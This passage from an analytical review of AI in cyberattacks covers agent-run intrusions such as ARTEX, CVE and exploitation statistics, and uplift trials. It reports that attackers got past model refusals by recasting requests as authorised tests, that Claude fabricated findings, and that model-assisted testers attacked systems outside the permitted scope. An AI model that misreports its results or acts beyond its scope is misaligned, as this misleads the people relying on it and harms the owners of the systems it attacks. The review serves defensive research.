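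Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, much as curl's maintainers had to check chatbot reports. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins and didn't name the victims or say how much data was stolen.

### Ransomware affiliates who approved each step

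Ransomware groups encrypt a victim's files, and often steal them too, then demand payment. Affiliates carry out the break-ins for a share of the money. In October 2026 the security company SOCRadar reported on affiliates of two such groups, INC and The Gentlemen (*INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware*, 2026). SOCRadar got its evidence from seven servers that the affiliates had left exposed, which held AI chats, stolen passwords and 46 builds of file-encrypting software (Ahmed, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, 2026).

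A human operator gave the agent instructions for a particular victim and reviewed every step, while the agent carried out the intrusion using commercial models. SOCRadar calls this arrangement "AI-executed, human-approved". One server recorded 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. When a model refused a request, the operator usually reworded it as an authorised test instead of changing models (The Hacker News, *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions*, 2026).

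The affiliates got in mainly through known flaws in remote-access and server-management products. Their records list seven flaws but mark only three as actively exploited. One of those three has a 2024 CVE, so anyone still exposed to it had been slow to patch. A fourth flaw was ready for use but had no confirmed break-ins, and the affiliates had only developed or mentioned attacks on the remaining three.

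After a break-in, reused passwords helped the affiliates more than anything else. At one victim, a single password opened the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the security management software. An attacker without AI could have used it just as well. The affiliates also had tools for disabling security software, but according to their own logs, these had mixed results against the products large companies use.

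SOCRadar estimates that the affiliates targeted 62 organisations, not all of which were necessarily victims. The 46 builds don't show how many attacks ended with encrypted files. The link to the two ransomware groups and the conclusion that the main operator speaks Russian are SOCRadar's assessments.

Other investigators have found attackers dividing the work between themselves and models in different ways. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who let a DeepSeek model choose targets, find exploit tools and start attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from flaws that the attacker exploited by hand. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* found signs that a person carried out some parts of a ransomware attack and an agent carried out others.

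An attack can do a lot of harm even when a model only assists the attacker. An attacker called CyberXero used Claude Code in a campaign that reached the administration pages of 429 WordPress sites and stole more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026).

### ARTEX, a testing tool that attackers adopted within weeks

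ARTEX is the closest equivalent to Metasploit for language model agents. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 as free software for authorised testing. The operator supplies a target and a goal. One agent divides the goal into tasks, and others carry them out with security tools and record their findings in a shared map of the target, according to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026). ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator must connect one. Attackers mostly choose cheap DeepSeek models, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

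Attackers were using ARTEX by August. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied it, and a commercial version now exists. Metasploit's code would be equally hard to take out of circulation.

ARTEX still depends on older tools. Agents like it run ordinary scanners and use services that map the internet or sell stolen passwords. Unlike Cobalt Strike, ARTEX has no built-in way to control machines after a break-in, so Cisco Talos often found separate remote-control software on the same servers as ARTEX.

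In one of the worst published cases, ARTEX users stole personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI. In another, an attack on customers of the ConnectWise Cloud Backup service, the intruders gained access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts, though they did not necessarily take data from all of them. *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Barracuda, itself a security company, was another victim.

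Some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours from the choice of target to privileged access. Human attackers could already be fast. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2024 criminals took 48 minutes on average to move from the first compromised machine to another. The two figures cover different parts of an attack, so comparing them doesn't show how much time ARTEX saves. Its clearer advantage is that one operator can attack many organisations at once.

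Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes intrusions in which ARTEX ran more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds. That speed makes it conspicuous, as does the recognisable text it left in the commands. Security software also blocked some of its attempts to reach victims' most important servers. But defenders who take half a day to read an alert may respond too late.

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives the best measure of how far the tool has spread. The security company found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were still running and open to the internet. Cisco Talos made a similar count for PentAGI, another agent of this kind. Next to Recorded Future's figures, the numbers are:

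| Tool | Servers found | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 1,441 | During 2020 |
| Metasploit | 1,122 | During 2020 |
| ARTEX | 1,608 | Online in early November 2026 |
| PentAGI | More than 700 | Online in mid-November 2026 |

ARTEX seems to have become about as visible in four months as Cobalt Strike was after eight years on the market. But the 2020 figures count only control servers that Recorded Future linked to malicious use, while the other two include any reachable installation, including those of testers, students and curious programmers.

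### From patch to exploit without a person

In September 2026 Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two months later, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported one. Google's researchers had found an exposed server running a group of agents called exploit_agent, connected to several models.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that watches popular web applications for patches. When one appears, the system compares the old code with the new, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. People have long found n-days by comparing versions, and the controlled tests described earlier showed that strong models can do it too. According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may get more from n-days than from looking for zero-days, because a patch narrows the search so much.

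exploit_agent competes more directly with Metasploit than ARTEX does. A Metasploit user has to wait for somebody to write a module, whereas exploit_agent tries to write its own exploit as soon as the patch is out.

The server also held data stolen from victims and ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and planting webshells, small programs that give an attacker control of a web server. Another script removed the webshells of rival attackers. Google inferred from the victims' data that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It also inferred from comments in the code that they speak Russian, though somebody else could have written or copied those comments. It did not name a group or state.

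Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that AI ran from beginning to end, but the Google wording he quotes refers more narrowly to automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Press accounts of the report don't give the number of exploits that worked. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, notes that some of the stolen data could have come from guessed passwords, and that a comment in the configuration describes the system as a "pilot". There is good evidence that somebody built such a system and aimed it at real websites, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

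In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to write an exploit for a zero-day flaw that let them bypass the second login step in a web-based administration tool. They planned to use it on a large scale, but mistakes in implementing it probably interfered with the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the supplier, which patched the flaw.

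Attacks on PaperCut's print-management software were more successful. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in it as zero-days. Within a day of disclosure, defenders had used language models to build working exploits. A campaign that began three days later hit hundreds of organisations, and the intruder took control of one organisation's whole network within minutes. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic, believes the attackers used models to build their exploits. The defenders' work makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

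### php2shell

The php2shell case of October 2026 shows how easily AI's role in finding a flaw is confused with its role in attacks. Php2shell refers to two flaws that had been in PHP for about a decade. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that researchers found them with the help of AI models. The PHP flaw that Calif and Wiz each found appears to be part of this case. An estimated 70% of websites run PHP, though not all of them were necessarily open to attack.

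The patches came out on 21 October. That day CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. Five days later it added them to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are using, and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems.

AI's role in finding the flaws is well supported because the people who found them described their methods. Much less is public about the attacks. A listing in the catalogue means that CISA has evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't identify the attackers or their tools. The attackers may have used a model to study the patch, worked out the exploit by hand or copied a published one. The five-day interval doesn't prove that they used AI either. In December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, attackers were exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java library, within hours of its disclosure.

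Hundreds of supposed php2shell exploits appeared within days. Google found most didn't work and thinks AI probably wrote them. They gave defenders more to test in the week when they most needed to be patching. Attackers had to sort through them too, but needed only one that worked.

AI also gave the defenders an advantage here because, as far as anyone knows, they found the flaws first. But publishing the patch alerted attackers to the flaws, and many website owners were bound to install it too late.

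### Who gets caught

Much of this evidence exists because attackers were careless. The ransomware affiliates and the operators of exploit_agent left servers open, and Check Point learned how criminals use ARTEX from inside the criminals' consoles, according to *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026). One extortion group, WhiteArmor, ran ARTEX from a server already tied to its website. More careful attackers may use agents better or not at all, and case reports are not enough to tell which.

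Each organization that reports these cases also sees only some of them. Anthropic can watch what people do with Claude, but not with a DeepSeek model on a private server. Security companies see mainly their own customers, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. Several reports of the same finding may also come from one source. For instance, the FBI's figure of more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles appears to come from Check Point's count of 1,608.

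The attackers with the most to gain from these tools may be the least interested in them. BushidoToken (2026), a researcher who tracks ransomware daily, reports in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* that smaller and newer groups are experimenting with agents, while affiliates of established groups such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida are conspicuously absent. An experienced affiliate whose method works has little reason to switch to one that is easier to detect.

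In *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026*, Takeda (2026) found signs that Qilin was using AI, but the group may have used it for some tasks without running an agent like ARTEX. Takeda also ranks The Gentlemen as the most active ransomware group in Japan, and SOCRadar found affiliates of that group using agents. It is hard to tell whether the other large groups avoid agents or hide them better.

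The strength of the evidence that an attacker used AI depends on what the attacker left behind. Saved conversations with a model are the best evidence, and Anthropic and SOCRadar both had them. Text that a particular AI agent leaves in its commands is also fairly good evidence, although another attacker could imitate it. Speed and tidy, heavily commented code are much weaker signs, because ordinary scripts are fast too and many programmers write neat code. Investigators can also miss AI use, because an attacker who used a model only to write an exploit may leave no sign of it.

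To judge how much a model added to an attack, an investigator would need to know what the same attackers could have done with Metasploit, a scanner and a list of stolen passwords. Even a complete record of the model's work wouldn't include that. None of these reports includes such a comparison, and the attackers themselves may not know what they could have done without the model.

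## Statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws

Case reports show that some attackers use language models, but not whether software as a whole has become more dangerous. Counts of all disclosed flaws and of exploited flaws provide broader evidence, but they rarely include which tools people used to find or exploit the flaws.

### Disclosures doubled in eight months

The main study of this year's figures is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. January's count was already above the 2025 average of about 4,000 a month, based on roughly 48,000 CVEs that year, so the rise did not start from an unusually low month.

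Google calls a flaw high-risk if exploiting it would have a notable, direct effect on security with no major obstacle, and if exploits should work reliably and on a wide scale. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of these flaws rose 167%, from 131 in January to 350 in August, while disclosures of all flaws rose 113%. The high-risk share grew from 2.6% to 3.3%. Part of the increase is due to some suppliers disclosing many flaws at once, so comparing two single months can exaggerate the trend.

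A CVE count also depends on who files CVEs. The CVE Program now lets more organisations issue the identifiers, which by itself increases the number of records, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, mostly before language models found many flaws. Other practices lower the count. Mozilla put 316 Firefox bugs under three CVEs, and cloud companies often repair their own services without requesting any.

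Even so, filing habits are unlikely to have changed enough between January and August to double the total, so better searching probably accounts for much of the rise. In May, VulnCheck reported that CVEs from Apache, which maintains a lot of open-source software, had increased by more than 170%. Apache takes part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models.

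### How AI-found flaws differ

Google compared the flaws it identified as likely discovered by AI with all the others. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives these shares, apart from the last row, which is what remains after subtracting the low and medium ratings:

| | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
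| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium | About 3% | About 3% |

AI-found flaws are therefore more often medium-risk and less often trivial, but they don't seem to be high-risk more often than other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers send their agents to infrastructure and to code that guards privileges. Human experts with the same assignments might find a similar mix.

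The classification is unreliable. CVE records have no standard field for AI, so a flaw usually counts as AI-discovered only if somebody has publicly credited an AI tool. If a researcher uses a model but doesn't mention it, the flaw is not counted as AI-discovered. Companies that sell AI systems have an incentive to mention them. If people credit AI mainly for their more impressive finds, the table exaggerates the difference.

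VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) used a more transparent method, combining a Berkeley research group's list with VulnCheck's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited 14 of the resulting 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as VulnCheck's rate for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of the AI-found flaws are also recent, so attackers have had less time to use them.

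These 14 cases don't show that attackers used AI. One of them is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. Defenders were running the agent, but its discovery still gave attackers a new n-day. Google regards such cases as an early indicator and not yet a trend (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

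### Exploited flaws: three counts

Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. Google observed exploitation of 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. The number they use is rising, but by how much depends on who counts:

| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 in the year | 141 in eight months | +67% |
| CISA's catalogue | 224 by 27 November | 324 by 27 November | +45% |
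| VulnCheck | 884 in the year | 495 in six months | +12% |

The figures for CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws come from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), and a separate tally, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*, matches them for every month from January to October. VulnCheck's list is much broader. The company saw attackers exploit 61 of its 495 flaws on its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those.

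Timing explains much of the disagreement between CISA and VulnCheck. From January to July, CISA added 172 flaws, 13% more than in the same months of 2025 and close to VulnCheck's figure. From August to 27 November it added 152, more than twice as many as a year earlier. VulnCheck concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", but its data ended in June, before the sharpest rise.

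That rise might partly reflect the new patching rules for federal agencies that CISA (2026) issued in June to replace its old ones. The new rules prioritize high-risk flaws, which could have affected which flaws CISA lists or how quickly it lists them. But Google separately counts zero-days, which it defines as flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is public, and that count also jumped in August, to 22, compared with an average of 11 a month in 2026.

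All of the growth in Google's figures was in exploited flaws that it rates as high-risk. Attackers exploited 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, which is four times the monthly rate. The totals also include 99 other flaws in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, or 8.25 a month in both periods. News of an attack may sometimes influence Google's rating, however.

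Most of the increase was in n-days, which rose from roughly two or three a month to seven, while zero-days rose from about eight a month to 11. Google says attackers may be using language models to study patches and published proofs of concept, as exploit_agent was built to do. That would explain the pattern, but so would a larger supply of serious flaws.

The number of exploited flaws can rise without a rise in every kind of crime. CISA marks the flaws in its catalog that ransomware groups are known to use, and 28 of the 2026 additions have this mark, compared with 29 in the same part of 2025.

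Older studies found that attackers exploited a larger share of flaws, about 5.5% of those published from 2009 to 2018. The difference doesn't mean that software has become safer, because the older flaws had years to attract an attacker and the researchers used different sensors. VulnCheck's series is more consistent. It divides the exploited flaws added in each half-year by the CVEs published in the same period, and this ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. But many of the exploited flaws are older than the CVEs they are divided by, and issuing CVEs more widely lowers the ratio even if attackers behave as before. Zero Day Clock does not divide the two counts for this reason.

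### How soon attacks begin

For each of its 495 flaws, VulnCheck measured the time from the CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation:

| Time to first evidence | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

The evidence that attackers have become faster is mixed. The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, but the share exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within a month was about the same as in 2024 and 2025.

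A surge in disclosures can shorten the median time from disclosure to exploitation even if attackers act no faster. Suppose attackers exploit ten of each year's new flaws immediately and another ten a year later. While disclosures stay constant, half of the flaws first exploited in any year are new. If disclosures double one year, attackers exploit 20 new flaws and ten from the previous year, so two thirds are new. Tracking the flaws disclosed in each month as a separate group would avoid this problem.

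Rapid7's figures for the third quarter show much faster exploitation than VulnCheck's data, in which only 39% of exploitation began within a month. Pogorelec (2026) uses one of Rapid7's figures in her title, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, and Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports an average of three days for high-severity flaws. The two companies' data cover different periods and probably count different sets of flaws, so the gap is not good evidence that exploitation suddenly accelerated over the summer.

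Rapid7 also found AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked, which is probably an underestimate because investigators can easily miss it.

### What happens after an exploit becomes public

Exploit libraries offer a much longer record of what happens when anyone can get a working attack. The estimate of 5.5% comes from Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020), in *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction*, who studied about 76,000 flaws. Attackers had exploited 4,183 of them. Exploit code was public for 9,726, and about half of the exploited flaws were in that group. This implies the following rates:

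| | Flaws | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public exploit code | 9,726 | About 2,090 | 22% |
| Without it | About 66,300 | About 2,090 | 3% |

Attackers were about seven times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code for it was public. But half of the flaws they used had no public exploit code, so attackers often didn't wait for others to publish it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses such data to estimate the chance that attackers will try to exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes the scores. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* (2021), by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, describes the first version, which used data on 25,159 flaws published between mid-2016 and mid-2018. Attackers exploited 921 of these flaws, or 3.7%, within a year.

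That version used logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each characteristic of a flaw, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. A finished exploit in Metasploit or one of two similar frameworks had a weight of 2.00, which multiplies the odds of exploitation by e^2.00, or about 7.4. A flaw that otherwise had a 2% chance of exploitation would then have a 13% chance. Published proof-of-concept code had a weight of 1.50, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

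These weights describe associations and don't show that releasing a module causes attacks. In the same model, being in a Microsoft product had a weight of 2.44, higher than the weight for a finished exploit. Microsoft's software runs on many machines, which makes its flaws attractive to both attackers and module writers.

### Why modules and attacks go together

This is a case of confounding, because the software's popularity attracts both attackers and module writers, as does a flaw that is easy to exploit. Sometimes the attack comes first, as with the Langflow flaw, which attackers were using a month before its module appeared.

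EPSS is trained on data from sensors that detect attacks on particular flaws. The people who write the detection rules often work from public exploits, so the sensors are more likely to miss attacks on flaws with no public exploit. The sensors also record attempts, many of which fail.

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, tried to reduce the confounding with a method from medicine, comparing exploited flaws with similar unexploited ones. A public proof of concept was still a much better sign of exploitation than a high severity score, and an exploit for sale on the black market was an even better sign. However, matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as how much attackers wanted access to a particular product.

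Another approach is to follow the same flaw over time. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks on them increased by a factor of up to 100,000. The software's popularity can't have grown much on the day of disclosure, so it doesn't explain the increase. But disclosure may bring a description, a patch and exploit code at almost the same time, and the study can't separate their effects.

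Publishing a working exploit probably leads to more attacks, especially by people who couldn't have written one, but the sevenfold difference overstates the effect. Skilled groups depend less on published exploits. VulnCheck found that researchers first identified 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware through attacks that used them as zero-days. About a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

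Language models may also be making public exploits a weaker warning sign. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed more than 20,000 public exploits and write-ups in 2025 and over 17,800 by mid-August 2026, a pace about 40% higher. Fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear for prominent flaws, as happened with php2shell, and many repositories contain no exploit code. When writing an exploit took a skilled person several days, its existence showed that somebody thought the flaw was worth the effort. Forecasts that give fake AI-written exploits the same weight will be less accurate.

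### More disclosures, but how many more attacks?

VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 show why it is hard to get from disclosures to harm. Compared with the previous six months, CVEs rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%. The number of attacks also depends on how many attacks each exploited flaw leads to, which VulnCheck's counts don't include. The same published figures are compatible with all of these outcomes:

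| Attacks per exploited flaw | Change in total attacks | Compared with the 45% rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +10% | Smaller |
| Up 32% | +45% | Equal |
| Doubled | +120% | Larger |

In the middle row, for instance, 1.10 times 1.32 is 1.45. The first outcome is likely if most of the extra flaws are obscure, or if owners patch them before attackers exploit them. The last is possible if agents let one operator use the same exploit against many more organisations, as ARTEX's users have tried to do.

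Data on break-ins would be a better guide to harm. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarises the 2026 edition of an annual data breach report, in which 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up 55% from the year before. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%. Slower patching can increase harm even if attackers' tools stay the same. The rising share also doesn't prove that more breaches began with exploited flaws, because other ways of breaking in may have become less common.

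### Data that would separate searching from harm

To tell whether AI has improved the search for flaws, researchers would need CVE records that include how each flaw was found, such as by a fuzzer or a model, and when it entered the code. They could then check whether models are reducing the backlog of old flaws or keeping up with new ones.

To measure harm, investigators would need to know when attackers first exploited each flaw, how many organisations they broke into, and whether a patch was available at the time. The dates in CISA's catalogue show when the agency listed a flaw, which can be well after attacks began. A fixed set of decoy machines, running the same software from year to year, would help distinguish a rise in attacks from an improvement in detection.

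Measuring the effect of publishing exploits requires a different kind of evidence. Metasploit's reviewers sometimes delay a module because they are busy, regardless of how much attackers want the flaw. Researchers could come close to an experiment by comparing attacks on flaws whose modules were delayed this way with attacks on similar flaws whose modules came out promptly. They could do the same with language models when a company releases a more capable one in some countries, or to some customers, before others. They would need to know where the attackers were and which model they used, and at present only the companies that run the models can see much of that.

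## User studies and surveys: how much skill the tools replace

Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities. They give two similar groups the same task and let only one group use the model. The better studies assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups are unlikely to differ much in skill or motivation.

### What each tool asks of its user

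Each kind of tool replaces some skills but still requires others:

| | To start | To use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | Prepare the program, write a test driver and choose sample inputs | Sort the crashes, judge which ones matter, and build any exploit separately |
| Metasploit | Identify the target's software and version, then choose a module and a payload | Know what to do on a compromised machine |
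| Agent | Install it and describe the goal in ordinary language | Judge whether its claims are true and whether to continue |

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, point out that "script kiddies" used to need malicious code from more skilled programmers, whereas an agent can write and run it on demand. However, a beginner will find it hard to notice when an agent falsely reports success.

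### A randomised trial with 157 people

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with differing hacking experience used either ChatGPT or search engines. Its wider analysis concluded that early models might help both skilled and unskilled attackers, most notably with social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker).

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

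Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without a model. The other results suggest that novices gained more than people with a technical background:

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share who finished the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with a model, among those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

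The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, but the models may still have helped. If half of the participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people. If about half of those people finished the chain, a trial of that size would miss a true gain of 18 percentage points about two times in three. The speeds are also hard to interpret because they cover only people who finished. A model may have enabled some slower people to finish, which would make it look less helpful than it was.

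Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave these novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step.

Refusals also slowed people down. The model refused a request from half of the participants who had one, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could get from the released models with their safeguards on.

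### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published the trial in May 2026, when the models in it were already out of date. In a follow-up a month later, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung.

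The follow-up used newer models than the trial, and Claude Code could run commands itself, whereas people in the trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice. The follow-up can't show how much each change contributed. One model also used progress that another had already made on a target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

These problems are small compared with the difference in results. People had eight hours for the challenges, and almost none finished the harder ones. For these challenges, a user who can install Claude Code no longer seems to need security skills. But no novices took part in the follow-up, and a novice might stop the agent too early or misdirect it.

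Results from uplift studies can evidently go out of date within months. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running such trials. One solution they describe is a standard library of tasks, which would make it easier to repeat a study with newer models.

### Forty testers, with and without a model

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what a model adds to older tools. They paired 40 people, mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair a model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network. They all used Kali, a version of Linux that includes Metasploit and many other attack tools, so the people without a model still had an exploit library.

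The others could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through Claude Code. The results were:

| | With a model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted findings per person, mean | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Accepted findings per person, median | 14 | 2 |
| People with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who attacked machines outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had more findings and a higher score. The share of people who got into the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with the model. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 points, but even 25 would be a large gain.

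The highest individual score, however, came from somebody without a model. People without a model also made 16 distinct findings, including a critical one, that nobody with a model made. Of the 13 people who got into the internal network with a model, 12 used the same entry point. Two of the three who got in without a model went through a gateway that nobody with a model managed to exploit. If many people use the same model, they may all miss the same routes.

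Users still intervened about once every eight or nine minutes on average, most often to tell the model what to do next. When one participant's model reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to keep looking, and it eventually got into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent by itself. It made 22 findings, more than the average in either group, but never got into the internal network. They take this as a sign that deeper attacks still need a person. That may be right, but they ran the agent only once. If it had the same 65% chance of getting in as the people using it, a single run would fail about one time in three.

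### What testers report, and what reviewers reject

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, in a project funded by Peng Cheng Laboratory, where several of the researchers work. In the previous year, 159 respondents (95%) had used language models for testing, and more than half of these users relied mainly on general coding agents. Of the users, 87% said they still had to intervene, and 75% checked the model's output substantially before building on it.

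Even if a model could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep a person involved, most often to control risks and keep the test within its limits. Respondents volunteered through security communities, and about 96% of responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, so the survey may overstate how widely testers elsewhere use models.

An older survey, run in 2024 and 2025 and reported in *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), found more modest use. Its 153 respondents had all used language models for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does, usually without its source code. About a third used them often or always, and 68% called them only occasionally beneficial. This sample is also biased, because the researchers recruited mainly through their contacts and 43% of the respondents were students.

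Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of open-source maintainers, apart from informal polls such as Stenberg's. But the experiment by Yu and colleagues does include a controlled measure of report quality, because experts reviewed everything the participants submitted:

| | With a model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 411 | 139 |
| Accepted | 306 | 112 |
| Rejected | 105 (26%) | 27 (19%) |

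Testers who used a model submitted a somewhat higher share of bad findings, but they submitted so many more findings overall that reviewers had to reject about four times as many. Some rejected findings duplicated one the tester had already reported, so not all were false. Others claimed more than the tester had demonstrated or named the wrong machine.

### Novices and experts

Basque and colleagues also tested whether models help novices more than experts. They had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two small programs, one with a model and one without. With a model, novices understood about 98% more per minute, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts showed no significant gain.

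The size of the novices' gain is uncertain because the paper gives their rate without a model as 0.04 points per minute in one place and 0.06 in another. Their rate with a model was 0.07, so if 0.06 is correct, they gained only about a sixth. The novices had two years' experience on average, so the result may not apply to complete beginners.

The models of 2024 and 2025 could mislead people too. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory error that the model had suggested. People who used the vulnerability-finding feature more tended to understand the programs less well.

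By 2026, the best models could analyse the same two programs without a person. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Humans vs. Machines*. They could rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored more than one point below the top human group on a seven-point scale. If anyone can get such a result by letting the model work alone, the least skilled people gain the most. But these programs were small, and many larger ones would not fit into a model's working memory all at once.

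A model can perform worse with a person directing it than on its own. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest. The participants had access to the same models as several autonomous agents, the best of which would have come second among the human teams. Many users pasted in the task and asked for a solution. When that failed, some kept repeating the request without adding any information.

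Knowing how to use AI seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Among people who reported little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% (probably seven of 11) achieved middling or high scores. "AI experience" meant the number of security challenges they had solved with AI, so these people may have known more about security than they thought. People who reported expertise in both security and AI generally scored highest.

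A larger contest had the opposite result from the tests with novices. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams did better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The agents weren't randomly assigned, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, also has a commercial interest in the result. Its own account, *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, is aimed at executives who make security staffing decisions.

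A novice who succeeds with a model may not become more skilled. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's student contests and found a 43-point gap in improvement rates between students before and after AI tools arrived. They argue that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. But other things also changed over those six years, including who entered the contests.

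### How much money helps

Money is hardly an obstacle for short tasks. The agent that would have come second in Tang and colleagues' contest cost about $95 to run, and model use in Yu and colleagues' study cost about $7.50 per person.

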